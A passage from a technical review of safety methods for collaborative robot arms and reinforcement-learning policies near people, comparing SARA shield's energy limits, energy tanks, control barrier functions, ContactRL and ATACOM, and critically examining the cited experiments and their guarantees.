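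Finally, manufacturers of collaborative arms shape some links, or restrict the joints between them, so that the links can't close on a person. Engineers can list these pairs of links, and the shield then ignores them.

### Several body parts in the same gap

The thickness test has a loophole. If a hand is 10 centimetres thick and the gap under the arm is 15 centimetres, the arm can't trap one hand, but it can trap two that lie on top of each other.

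To close the loophole, the program builds a graph with one node for each body part of everyone present. It connects two nodes if their reachable occupancies overlap and the arm could dangerously clamp the two parts together, which excludes pairs such as the right hand and the right lower arm. Each connected group then counts as an additional body part. Its thickness is the sum of its members' thicknesses, its reachable occupancy is the union of theirs, and its clamping limit is the lowest in the group. The method also works for the hands of two different people.

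The rule is cautious. If a group includes the face, the face's low limit applies to everything in it, even where the arm could trap only a hand. But the program checks groups only for clamping, so the rule doesn't slow the arm down where everyone has room to move away.

### The energy limits and what they allow

A link's energy depends on the speeds of the joints and on how the arm's mass is distributed in its current posture, which the inertia matrix $B(q)$ describes. For contact with link $i$, the shield uses

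$$T_i=\tfrac12\,\dot q^{\top}E_i\,B(q)\,E_i\,\dot q$$

The matrix $E_i$ sets the speed of every joint beyond link $i$ to zero, because those joints don't move the link. The formula therefore ignores a spinning wrist when the upper part of the arm might touch someone. It includes motion in every direction, even sideways motion that contributes little to an impact, so it tends to overstate the danger. The shield calculates the energy at both ends of each interval and takes the larger value. It would miss a peak in between, though the error should be small if the intervals are short.

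Thumm and colleagues took the limits for blunt contact from a 2024 draft of ISO 10218-2. The limits for sharper shapes come from collision experiments on substitutes for human tissue, and using them requires assuming that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dew claws.

The next table gives a selection. It converts energy to speed with $v=\sqrt{2T/m}$, where $T$ is the energy and $m$ is the arm's *reflected mass*, the mass the arm seems to have when something hits it at a particular point and from a particular direction. Thumm and colleagues calculated a reflected mass of 4.261 kilograms for their arm in one of their tests. The speeds would differ in other postures.

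| Contact | Energy limit | Speed at 4.261 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt, free or clamped | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand, edge, free | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Hand, edge, clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |
| Hand, wedge, free | 2.0 J | 0.97 m/s |
| Hand, wedge, clamped | 0.05 J | 0.15 m/s |
| Chest, blunt, free or clamped | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Chest, edge, free | 0.2 J | 0.31 m/s |
| Face, blunt, free or clamped | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |

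For a tool with an edge, the limit for a hand that can move away is almost 19 times the limit for a clamped hand, while for a blunt tool the two limits are the same.

A single speed limit can be needlessly slow in some situations and dangerous in others. The industrial standard's reduced-speed mode, for example, caps the arm at 0.25 metres per second whatever it is holding. With this reflected mass, the arm has an energy of 0.13 joules at that speed. This is well within the limit for a blunt tool against a hand, but slightly above the limit for a blunt tool against the face and more than six times the limit for an edge that clamps the hand.

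The energy limit for contact with a free hand is higher for a wedge (2 joules) than for a blunt tool (0.49 joules). This is probably because the blunt limits are meant to prevent pain, while the limits for free contact with sharper shapes are only meant to prevent injury, so an arm that complies with them could still hurt someone.

### From energy to force

The standards treat a body part as a spring with stiffness $K$. As Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out in their review of contact limits, a spring that absorbs energy $T$ pushes back with a force of up to

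$$F=\sqrt{2KT}$$

For the chest, *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) gives a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and an energy limit of 1.6 joules, which together imply a force of 283 newtons. This is about twice the 140 newtons the paper lists as the maximum force for the chest, because ISO/TS 15066 lets a contact shorter than half a second reach at least twice the force of a sustained one.

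This matters for clamping, because a trapped person remains under pressure after the first impact. Energy scales with the square of the force, so the sustained limit of 140 newtons corresponds to 0.39 joules. Zanella and colleagues recommend the lower, sustained limits wherever clamping is possible, but SARA shield allows a blunt link 1.6 joules against the chest whether or not a person can be trapped. In the experiments, Thumm and colleagues handled the sustained force separately, using a sensor at the tip of the arm and a program that reacted within 100 milliseconds. The energy proof doesn't cover this reaction, and a sensor at the tip can't be relied on to detect that another link has trapped someone.

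If the person can move away, on the other hand, the energy limit is stricter than it needs to be. Some of the arm's energy then goes into pushing the body part along and some stays in the arm. In the two-mass model that Zanella and colleagues use, the share that compresses the tissue is

$$\frac{m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

where $m_R$ is the robot's reflected mass and $m_H$ the effective mass of the body part. For a hand of 0.6 kilograms and the 4.261-kilogram arm, this is 12%. If the person stiffens their arm so that all 5.6 kilograms of it resist, the share rises to 57%.

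According to the same model, the assumption about the person's own movement leaves out some impacts that exceed the limit. If the arm moves at 0.48 metres per second, the most the hand limit allows, and the hand moves towards it at 1.6 metres per second, the impact puts about 1.1 joules into the tissue, more than twice the limit.

### How much of its work the arm gets done

To find out how much the new rule helps, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at a table in the robot's workspace. Each person spent three minutes on each of five tasks: stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts of a modular robot. The robot stood still during the 30 recordings, and a simulation later added its pick-and-place movement between two positions at the outer edges of the shared workspace.

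The simulation ran this movement under each of seven safety rules and measured how far the arm got along its path compared with an arm that had no safety rule. The table shows the averages for a blunt tool.

| Safety rule | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop just before possible contact, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
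| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by reflected mass, assuming the person is still | 83.4% |
| SARA shield with clamping limits for every contact | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

With sharp tools, SARA shield still completed 92.5%. A check took 0.41 milliseconds on average. Thumm and colleagues count only four of the rules in the table as provably safe under their assumptions: the first, the third and both versions of SARA shield.

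SARA shield predictably did better than stopping before contact. Any motion that passes the older check also passes the new one, because an arm that can't touch anyone, or has already stopped, also meets the energy condition. The size of the difference, about 33 percentage points, is more interesting, but it depends on how closely the person and the arm share the space, and all five tasks called for very close work. Thumm and colleagues report p-values of around $10^{-11}$, but they count each recording as two data points, one with a blunt tool and one with a sharp one, and the recordings come from only six people.

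Thumm and colleagues attribute the increase from 82.3% to 92.6% to the distinction between clamped and free contact. That makes sense for sharp tools but is puzzling for blunt ones, because the published limits for blunt tools are the same for both types of contact. The rule for groups of body parts may be responsible, though they don't discuss this. If every contact counts as clamping, the lowest limit in a group applies much more often, so a hand near the face would get the face's limit.

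The people in the recordings never had to react to a moving arm, so Thumm and colleagues also ran the shield on a real Schunk arm while a user did the same tasks beside it. They set the tool type to an edge. With SARA shield, the arm completed 93.7% of the path that an unshielded arm would have covered in simulation, against 55.9% when it had to stop before contact. It barely slowed as it moved from one side to the other, and where it could have clamped a hand, it continued at a safe speed instead of waiting for the person to leave. These results are close to the simulated ones, but Thumm and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

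In all of these trials the arm followed a preset motion, so none of them tested a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The safety proof still applies to such a policy, since it holds for any intended motion, but the efficiency figures may not. A policy that is still exploring might reach the limits far more often than a smooth movement between two points, while a trained one might learn to keep away from the table when a hand is near. Energy limits could make handovers and other contact tasks easier to learn than the 5-millimetre rule did, but this study didn't test that.

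*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* applied the limits to learned controllers, though these were trained on demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. It describes two arms that fit and solder cables in a motor factory and slow down when someone comes near. At the reduced speed, the arms' peak energies were 0.295 and 0.167 joules. Both values are below the limits for blunt contact with the hand, arms and chest but above the limit for the face. Cutting the reduced speed from 70% to about 43% of normal would lower the higher value to roughly 0.11 joules, the face limit.

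This was a calculation from the arms' trajectories, and SARA shield wasn't running on the robots. The calculation also assumes blunt, unconstrained contact, but one arm was holding a soldering iron, and both were working over a table where they might trap a hand. If an edge clamped the hand, the limit would be 0.02 joules, and both arms would exceed it by a wide margin. Energy limits also don't account for burns from the soldering iron.

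### Measuring the force of a clamp

Thumm and colleagues then tested whether the real arm stayed within its limits. For clamping, they drove it into a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes five times, and the force stayed within the limit in all 100 collisions.

The experimenters manually set a body part's position in the shield to that of the sensor, so the tests bypassed the tracking of people. The tests show that the arm slows down enough once the shield has registered that clamping is possible.

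The strength of the evidence about injury depends on the tool. For blunt contact, Thumm and colleagues compared the measurements with force limits from the ISO standard. No standard gives force limits for edges, wedges or sheets, so they calculated these limits from their own energy limits with $F=\sqrt{2KT}$. Those 75 collisions are good evidence that the arm controls its energy and that the spring formula predicts the force. They can't show that 0.02 joules from an edge is harmless, because the force limit is based on that assumption.

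### What the pendulum can show

For free contact, the arm struck a heavy pendulum and knocked it backwards. A motion-tracking system measured how high the pendulum's centre of mass rose, and from the height $\Delta z$ one gets the energy it received:

$$T_P=m_P\,g\,\Delta z$$

Thumm and colleagues tested the shield with five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and six pendulum masses between 1.132 and 6.132 kilograms, with five collisions for each combination. They left out the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit to avoid damaging the robot. In all 145 collisions, the pendulum's energy was below the limit.

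They conclude that the arm's energy must have been below it too, since by conservation of energy the arm can't have had more energy than the pendulum reached. This is backwards, because conservation of energy means that the pendulum can't have received more energy than the arm had. The arm may have kept some of its energy, so the height of the swing measures only what the arm passed on.

The test is still informative, because one can calculate how much an arm should pass on. In a perfectly elastic collision with a pendulum at rest, the share is

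$$\eta=\frac{4\,m_R\,m_P}{(m_R+m_P)^2}$$

With the arm's reflected mass of 4.261 kilograms, and the pendulum treated as a simple mass, this gives:

| Pendulum mass | Share of the arm's energy passed on |
|---|---|
| 1.132 kg | 66% |
| 2.132 kg | 89% |
| 3.132 kg | 98% |
| 4.132 kg | almost 100% |
| 5.132 kg | 99% |
| 6.132 kg | 97% |

If the collisions were elastic, the four heavier pendulums would have recorded nearly all of the arm's energy in the direction of impact, so a reading below the limit would be strong evidence that the arm had stayed within it. With the lightest pendulum, the arm could have exceeded its limit by half and still produced a reading below it.

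Real collisions lose some energy. If the two bodies separate at only a fraction $e$ of the speed at which they met, the share falls to $\eta(1+e)^2/4$. With $e=0.5$ and equal masses, it is 56%. An arm that carried 0.9 joules, despite a 0.7-joule limit, would then give the pendulum only 0.51 joules and pass the test. Thumm and colleagues found readings far below the limit at higher speeds and suspected that the collisions weren't elastic, so the test is least conclusive where the arm was moving fastest.

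They add that the energy transferred in the contact was below the limits and would be safe for a person. This is a better reading of the data, since a person who can move away, like the pendulum, is exposed to only part of the arm's energy. But a stiff pendulum doesn't compress as flesh does, so even this comparison is approximate. Measuring the arm's joint speeds just before impact and calculating its energy from them would be a direct check.

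### Limiting energy with a virtual tank

Benzi and colleagues limit a robot's energy in a different way, by giving its controller a fixed budget. They call the budget an *energy tank*. It is a number in the control program, which falls whenever the motors put energy into the arm's motion and rises whenever they take energy out. While nothing touches the arm, its kinetic energy $H$ and the content of the tank $T$ always add up to the same total:

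$$H(t)=H(0)+T(0)-T(t)\le H(0)+T(0)-\varepsilon$$

The program never lets the tank fall below the reserve $\varepsilon$, so the arm's energy can't exceed the right-hand side. For example, if the arm starts at rest with 5 joules in the tank and a reserve of 3.4 joules, its energy can never exceed 1.6 joules, the limit for the chest. When the controller commands a force that would take the tank below the reserve, the program scales the force down but keeps its direction. If a person pushes the arm, the program also subtracts the energy of the push from the tank.

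The method works without the arm's inertia matrix, which SARA shield uses to calculate $T_i$ and which engineers don't always know accurately. However, the arm's motors must accept force commands.

Benzi and colleagues tested it only in simulation, on an arm with seven joints. The nearest body part was first the chest and then the shoulder, and the arm stayed within the energy limit for each. It often moved faster than the speed limit calculated from ISO/TS 15066, and they take this as a sign that the speed limit is too cautious. But part of the difference seems to come from using two different contact limits for the chest. They calculated the speed limit from the 140-newton limit for sustained contact, which corresponds to 0.39 joules, but filled the tank according to the short-contact limit of 1.6 joules, which alone would allow about twice the speed.

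Another of their observations supports energy limits more clearly. Late in the movement, the arm reached its energy limit while its tip was still below the speed limit. An arm with seven joints can move its elbow without moving its tip, so a limit on the tip's speed doesn't limit the energy of the elbow's motion.

The tank's main weakness compared with SARA shield is that it applies the limit for whichever body part is nearest at the moment, without looking ahead. In the simulation, this limit rose from 1.6 to 2.5 joules, so the arm could speed up. If a person turned so that the limit fell from 2.5 to 1.6 joules, an arm already at the higher energy would immediately exceed the limit, and scaling down the requested force wouldn't necessarily slow it. Benzi and colleagues leave it to later work to formally prove safety during such changes. SARA shield avoids the problem by checking the whole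 trajectory in advance for every body part the arm could reach.

Zanella and colleagues cite a study in which a deep reinforcement learning agent learned to do its task within an energy tank's limit, and they note that the tank can enforce the limit both during and after training. It is difficult to choose how much energy to put in the tank. The arm may run out before it finishes the task if there is too little, but if there is too much, the limit never takes effect and the controller can release a dangerous amount of energy in a very short time. Some newer designs therefore limit power as well, though at least one of them can't enforce a strict upper limit on energy and power at once.

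## Barrier functions and constrained action spaces: ContactRL and ATACOM

The shields described so far keep a braking plan in reserve and check it against everything the person might do before the arm stops. ContactRL and ATACOM use safety layers that don't need a stored plan. Many times a second, these layers calculate how close the arm is to breaking the safety condition and how fast it is getting closer, and correct the command accordingly. ContactRL lets a robot take small objects from a person's palm, a task that involves touching the person. ATACOM reshapes the set of actions the policy chooses from.

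### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* $h$ gives every state $x$ a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside:

$$\mathcal{C}=\{x: h(x)\ge 0\}$$

The mathematician Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when $h$ never decreases at the edge. But a controller that acted only at the edge would have to act very abruptly. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the modern condition, which applies everywhere in the set:

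$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the command to the motors and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The value of $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but its allowed rate of decrease shrinks as it approaches zero.

Suppose the arm's tip moves straight towards a hand and must stay at least 10 centimetres away. With a gap of $d$ metres, $h=d-0.1$. If the motors set the approach speed $u$ directly and the hand is still, then $\dot h=-u$. Choosing $\alpha(h)=2h$ gives

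$$u\le 2\,(d-0.1)$$

The tip may approach the hand at up to 0.8 metres per second from 50 centimetres away, at up to 0.2 metres per second from 20 centimetres, and not at all from 10 centimetres. If the hand moves towards the arm at speed $w$, the limit drops by $w$. If a hand 20 centimetres away approaches at 1 metre per second, the limit is −0.8, so the arm has to back away at 0.8 metres per second or more.

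An arm with several joints can meet the condition in many ways, and the program picks the command closest to the one the policy requested:

$$u^{*}=\arg\min_{u}\ \lVert u-u_{\pi}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha(h(x))$$

This is action projection, and for most robots it is a quadratic program because $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command. With a single constraint and no motor limits, the program has a closed-form solution.

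Ames and colleagues state the theorem behind the method, which is that any sufficiently smooth controller that always meets the condition keeps the system in the safe set and leads it back after a disturbance. If noise has pushed the tip 2 centimetres too close, $h$ is −0.02, and the condition requires the arm to retreat at 4 centimetres per second or more. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) also covers an older type of barrier that is undefined outside the set, so it can't be used to bring the system back. Under a lasting disturbance, the guarantee is weaker. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the system stays within a somewhat larger set than the intended one.

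Finding a suitable $h$ is the difficult part. By definition, every state must allow at least one command that meets the condition and that the motors can execute. If a hand 50 centimetres away approaches at 2 metres per second, the arm in the example has to retreat at 1.2 metres per second. If its top speed is 1 metre per second, it can't retreat fast enough, and the theorem no longer applies.

When commands set the motors' acceleration, they have no immediate effect on $\dot h$. Designers usually include the approach speed $v$ in the function, for example $h_2=2(d-0.1)-v$, and apply the condition to $h_2$ instead. At the edge of this new set, where $h_2=0$, an arm moving at 0.8 metres per second has to decelerate at 1.6 m/s². With a factor of 20 instead of 2, the arm could keep that speed until 4 centimetres before the limit, but would then have to decelerate at 16 m/s². A point 0.7 metres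 from a joint that brakes at 10 rad/s², the figure from the 2022 shield, can decelerate at only 7 m/s². The designer of a barrier function therefore has to allow for the braking distance in advance, whereas a shield calculates it in every cycle.

### Training a robot to touch a palm

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to pick screws and similar objects from an open hand. The study used a UR3e, a small six-joint arm, with a two-finger gripper, and treated contact above 50 newtons as uncomfortable.

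Mulkana and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with soft actor-critic. The policy took as input the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and output the gripper's next small displacement. To keep the simulation fast, they modeled the hand as a flat plate weighing half a kilogram. The reward had four terms, which favored reaching the object, making gentle contact, moving smoothly, and taking large steps far from the hand and small ones near it.

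They write the contact reward as two formulas, one for forces up to 50 newtons and one for forces above. Both simplify to

$$r_{\text{contact}}=50-F_N$$

where $F_N$ is the force on the palm, so nothing special happens at 50 newtons. With the weight of 2 that they chose, a touch at 10 newtons earns 80 points and one at 60 newtons loses 20. Reaching the object earns 500 points, so, ignoring the smaller terms, even a blow of almost 300 newtons scores better than never touching the hand. The policy learned to touch gently because gentler contact always scores higher, but the reward contains no limit. (The smoothness term also has the wrong sign as printed and would reward jerky motion, presumably by mistake.)

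The contact term still made a large difference. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated attempts. Adding the contact term cut this to 13%, and using the full reward cut it to 0.2%. Mulkana and colleagues then compared the full-reward version with two constrained methods over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Success | Mean time | Mean force | Episodes above 50 N |
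|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.50 s | 9.90 N | 1 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 33.33% | 0.35 s | 6.09 N | 7 |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrangian penalty | 55.60% | 1.08 s | 14.77 N | 1 |

Both methods had one violation, so the advantage over the Lagrangian method is a higher success rate. The figures are slightly inconsistent. The abstract gives a different success rate, 87.7%, and one violation in 1,000 episodes is 0.1%, not the reported 0.20%.

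### What the energy barrier guarantees

The policy alone gives no guarantee, so Mulkana and colleagues added a barrier on the gripper's kinetic energy when they moved to the real robot:

$$h=0.30\ \text{J}-\tfrac12\,m\,v^2,\qquad m=0.93\ \text{kg}$$

The paper describes a quadratic program that also steers towards the target, but the algorithm it prints is simpler. The algorithm smooths the policy's command and, if the resulting speed exceeds $\sqrt{2\cdot 0.30/0.93}\approx 0.80$ metres per second, scales it down to that speed. The barrier is thus a fixed speed cap that does not depend on how far away the hand is.

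Mulkana and colleagues argue that the cap keeps the contact force below 50 newtons because force is the rate at which momentum changes. But a cap on energy doesn't determine that rate, which also depends on how long the stop takes, and therefore on how stiff the hand is. A 0.93-kilogram mass moving at 0.80 metres per second has a momentum of 0.75 newton-seconds. Stopping it in 20 milliseconds takes an average force of 37 newtons, and stopping it in 5 milliseconds takes about 150.

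ISO/TS 15066 gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. By the spring formula used for SARA shield's limits, the energy that 50 newtons allow is

$$T=\frac{F^2}{2K}=\frac{50^2}{2\cdot 75{,}000}\approx 0.017\ \text{J}$$

The barrier permits 18 times as much energy. The hand's stiffness would have to be about 4 newtons per millimetre for 0.30 joules to produce only 50 newtons.

The moving mass is also uncertain. A value of 0.93 kilograms is plausible for the gripper alone, but the arm's links move with it. Mulkana and colleagues don't explain how they chose this figure. For comparison, the next table includes the reflected mass of 4.261 kilograms that Thumm and colleagues calculated for a different arm. A free hand is assumed to weigh 0.6 kilograms.

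| Moving mass | Hand | Peak force at 0.80 m/s | Speed that gives 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 kg | free | 133 N | 0.30 m/s |
| 0.93 kg | trapped | 212 N | 0.19 m/s |
| 4.261 kg | free | 160 N | 0.25 m/s |
| 4.261 kg | trapped | 454 N | 0.09 m/s |

None of these cases supports the 50-newton guarantee at the permitted speed. With the smaller mass, the barrier would at least keep the arm within the 0.49-joule limit for blunt contact with a hand, but with the larger mass the arm would carry 1.37 joules, almost three times that limit.

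An energy barrier also does not limit how hard the motors push after contact. The UR3e ran under position control, which drives the arm toward the commanded position whatever is in the way. If someone's hand is resting on a table and the commanded position is 1 millimetre inside the hand, a stiff arm can press with up to 75 newtons while hardly moving. Zhang and colleagues describe this conflict between controlling position and limiting force as a general difficulty of contact tasks. They add that a single smooth barrier function often stops being valid when contact begins or changes, because the equations of motion change abruptly.

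### Forces in 360 handovers

Twelve people took part in the tests on the real robot. Each held five objects in two positions, three times each, for a total of 360 handovers. The force on the palm stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 newtons in 95% of them. A cylinder and a screw produced the highest forces and a cube the lowest.

These forces are reassuring, but the barrier probably had little to do with them. In the spring model, a free hand feels 10 newtons when the gripper arrives at about 0.06 metres per second, far below the cap of 0.80, so the low forces suggest that the policy had learned to arrive slowly. Mulkana and colleagues don't report any real handovers made without the barrier, so we can't tell whether it ever slowed the arm near a hand. The force sensor may also have missed short peaks, because it took a reading every 4 milliseconds and the whole impact lasts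 only about 7 milliseconds in the same model.

ContactRL doesn't report how many of the 360 handovers succeeded without help. In a separate test of 30 reaching movements, only half ended within a centimetre of the target. Participants were told to act cautiously, and some adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. A careful person who brings the object to the gripper may well experience less force than someone who is looking elsewhere. The degrees of freedom in the statistical analysis of the forces also correspond to eight participants instead of twelve, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other four.

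### How ATACOM builds its action space

ATACOM stands for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". Instead of correcting the policy's choice, as a projection does, it changes what the policy's numbers mean, so that every choice becomes a permitted movement. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, give the full theory. The construction has five steps:

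1. The designer writes each rule as $k(s)\le 0$. For the 10-centimetre gap, $k=0.1-d$.
2. A *slack variable* $\mu\ge 0$ turns the rule into an equation, $c=k(s)+\mu=0$. Here the slack is the room left before the limit, $\mu=d-0.1$. All pairs of state and slack that solve the equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and the rule holds as long as the system stays on it.
3. The slack gets an artificial command of its own, $\dot\mu=\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $\alpha(\mu)$ shrinks to zero with the slack. A typical choice is $\alpha(\mu)=e^{\beta\mu}-1$. The slack can then approach zero but never reach it in finite time.
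4. The program works out which commands leave $c$ unchanged. They satisfy $\psi+J_u\,[u_s;u_\mu]=0$. The *drift* $\psi$ is the change in $k$ that would occur without any command, for example because the hand is moving, and the matrix $J_u$ describes the effect of the commands.
5. The program computes a set of directions $B_u$ along the surface, and the policy's action $u$ says how far to move in each of them.

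The complete command is

$$\begin{bmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J_u^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J_u^{\dagger}c+B_u\,u$$

where $J_u^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J_u$. The first term cancels the drift, the second brings the system back to the surface after an error, and the third carries out the policy's action. Substituting this command into the rate of change of $c$ leaves $\dot c=-\lambda c$, whatever the policy chose. If $c$ starts at zero it stays there, and any error shrinks exponentially.

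In the example with the hand, the tip moves at the requested speed multiplied by $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. With $\beta=10$ per metre, a tip asked to approach at 0.5 metres per second moves at 0.5 with 40 centimetres of room, 0.43 with 10 and 0.11 with 2. Sideways movement stays free, so the arm can slide past the hand. If the hand approaches, the first term makes the arm retreat at a quarter of the hand's speed with 10 centimetres of room and 95% of it with 2.

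With ATACOM, different requests produce different movements as long as there is any slack. This largely avoids the aliasing that makes projection hard to learn from, so the program can record the policy's original action. ATACOM also needs only matrix operations, while a barrier function with several constraints needs a solver. In a drone simulation, Liu and colleagues found that this shortened a 5-hour training run by only 7 minutes, but that ATACOM was safer and coped better with disturbances. They attribute this to its gradual response near the limit. If no permitted command exists, the solver fails, whereas ATACOM returns the nearest compromise, which keeps the robot running but violates the constraints.

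The proof requires a known model of the robot, differentiable rules, and at least as many independent commands as there are rules at their limit at any one time. It also requires motors that can carry out the resulting command. Liu and colleagues tested this last requirement on a simulated seven-joint arm that plays air hockey. When the program overestimated the arm's top speed, the arm broke its rules more often because it couldn't perform the corrections. Even with the right top speed, it broke a rule in 0.1% of episodes.

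A real arm then continued learning air hockey for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours. Its success rate rose from 12% to 71%, and the largest violations measured in the regular evaluations were close to zero. This is evidence that a policy can keep exploring on hardware with such a safety layer. However, the rules only kept the arm within its joint limits and away from the table, and nobody was in its workspace.

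A drawback of the scaling is that it slows the arm's retreat as well as its approach. With 2 centimetres of room, the arm in the example also backs away at only 0.11 metres per second when the policy requests 0.5. In *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) switch off every rule whose limit the requested action would move the robot away from. Simulated arms and a drone learned faster with this change, and violations generally fell or stayed about the same, except at the start of training.

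Magliano and colleagues say that the original guarantee still holds with a perfect model, but a narrow gap seems to be an exception. Suppose the tip is in the corner between a hand and a slanting wall, and the requested action leads into the wall and slightly away from the hand. The program switches off the rule about the hand, then removes the part of the movement that leads into the wall. The remaining movement can lead towards the hand. Checking the rules again after the correction would catch this.

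### A robot with a cup and a distracted person

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested an earlier form of ATACOM near people. The TIAGo++, a mobile robot with an arm, had to deliver a cup without tilting it while a person reached for things on the same table.

A human body has no simple formula for its surface, so they used a neural network that estimates the distance from any point in space to a body in a given posture. They placed such points along the robot and required each to keep a set distance:

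$$\delta_i-\hat d\big(p_i(q),q_o\big)\le 0$$

Here $p_i(q)$ is the position of point $i$ when the robot is in posture $q$, $q_o$ is the person's posture, $\hat d$ is the estimated distance, and $\delta_i$ is the required distance. The network is differentiable, so ATACOM can use it like any other rule.

The simulated person replayed motion-capture recordings and did not react to the robot. Over two million training steps, the robot collided 9.2 times on average, with a standard deviation of 8.11. At 30 commands per second, the rate in Liu and colleagues' other arm tasks, this is about one collision every two hours. That is a low number for a policy learning from scratch, but a hard guarantee that held would have prevented every collision. They don't break the collisions down by cause, and they tested no other method on this task because the alternatives had done worse on easier ones.

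They then ran 25 trials with a real person, who looked at a phone while reaching for an object. A motion-capture system tracked the person, and the cup held sugar instead of water. The robot succeeded in 96% of the trials and never touched the person, and the smallest distance between them averaged 18.5 centimetres. Twenty-five trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues say that the method needs an accurate tracking controller and "perfect perception".

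### When the distance is learned

When a neural network estimates the distance, ATACOM's proof guarantees only that the estimate $\hat d$ stays above the threshold $\delta$. If the estimate is never more than $e$ too high, the true distance is at least $\delta-e$, so a 10-centimetre threshold and a worst-case error of 3 centimetres guarantee a distance of 7 centimetres. The designers therefore need a bound on the error for every posture a person might take. A small average error on test data doesn't provide one, and Liu and colleagues give no such bound for people. The distance also applies only to the chosen points on the robot, so the thresholds have to be large enough to cover the parts of the arm between them.

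Günster, Liu and colleagues went further and learned the rule itself in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their network estimates the total future violation from a given state under the current policy, so it also accounts for dangers several steps ahead. If the true value is zero, the policy will not break the rule from that state. According to Magliano and colleagues, the method adjusts its threshold to compensate for errors in the estimate, and looser thresholds led to more violations in their tests. The network also needs examples of violations to learn from, which is the same drawback near people as in constrained reinforcement learning.

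### Discrete steps and unknown velocities

The theory behind both barrier functions and ATACOM assumes that the program corrects the command continuously. Real programs do so at intervals, and Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining violations in air hockey mainly to the low rate of 50 corrections per second, along with tracking errors. In the 20 milliseconds between two corrections, a hand moving at 2 metres per second and an arm at 0.5 can close a gap of 5 centimetres. At the 30 corrections per second used in the 2022 arm tasks, they can close more than 8. A larger required distance can cover this, but the published theorems don't include the necessary proof of how large it must be.

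The person's velocity matters even more, because the program needs it to calculate the drift. Liu and colleagues measured its effect in a two-dimensional simulation in which a simple hand-written controller steered a robot past moving obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes per setting in which the robot reached its target in time without a collision, for obstacles that moved in circles.

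| Obstacles and their top speed | Exact velocity | Estimated from positions | Velocity ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, half the robot's speed | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 10, half the robot's speed | 100% | 93% | 55% |
| 10, equal to the robot's speed | 90% | 64% | 34% |
| 10, 1.5 times the robot's speed | 87% | 58% | 24% |

Even exact velocities weren't enough when obstacles were faster than the robot, or when several closed in at once and blocked every escape route. Velocities estimated from positions are also noisy. If each position can be off by 1 centimetre and the measurements are 20 milliseconds apart, the estimated velocity can be wrong by up to 1 metre per second.

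Part of the guarantee still holds if the velocity error has a known bound. Liu and colleagues prove that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded violation. For a distance rule, the violation is at most the unknown speed divided by $\lambda$. If the program has only an upper limit of 1.6 metres per second for the hand's speed, and $\lambda$ is 10 per second, the hand can come 16 centimetres closer than the rule allows, so a required gap of 10 centimetres would not prevent contact. Raising $\lambda$ shrinks the violation, but a large $\lambda$ makes the arm overshoot if corrections are infrequent. In every case the arm must be able to retreat as fast as the hand approaches.

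### Compared with a verified braking plan

A braking plan requires much less of the arm, which only has to stop in time. The shield also doesn't need the person's velocity, and once braking has begun it needs no new measurements. ATACOM needs a new measurement for every correction and accounts only for the present moment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can leave a robot trapped between several obstacles. If the ATACOM layer then fails, the arm may still be moving when it touches someone.

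ATACOM lets the arm slide around a person or back away, whereas path-consistent braking can only slow the arm along its path. It also adjusts movements gradually, so a policy can learn close to the safety limit without constant emergency stops. But a correction can push the arm into postures that were rare or absent in the policy's training. This matters most for policies learned from demonstrations. Römer and colleagues have since compared barrier functions with path-consistent braking on such policies.

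ContactRL's barrier is simpler than either. It takes a few operations per cycle, and since the speed cap doesn't depend on where the person is, an error in tracking them can't disable it. It also allows the contact that a handover needs. But unlike SARA shield, it covers only the gripper and uses one mass and one energy limit for every situation.

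## Diffusion and vision-language-action policies tested with people: PACS

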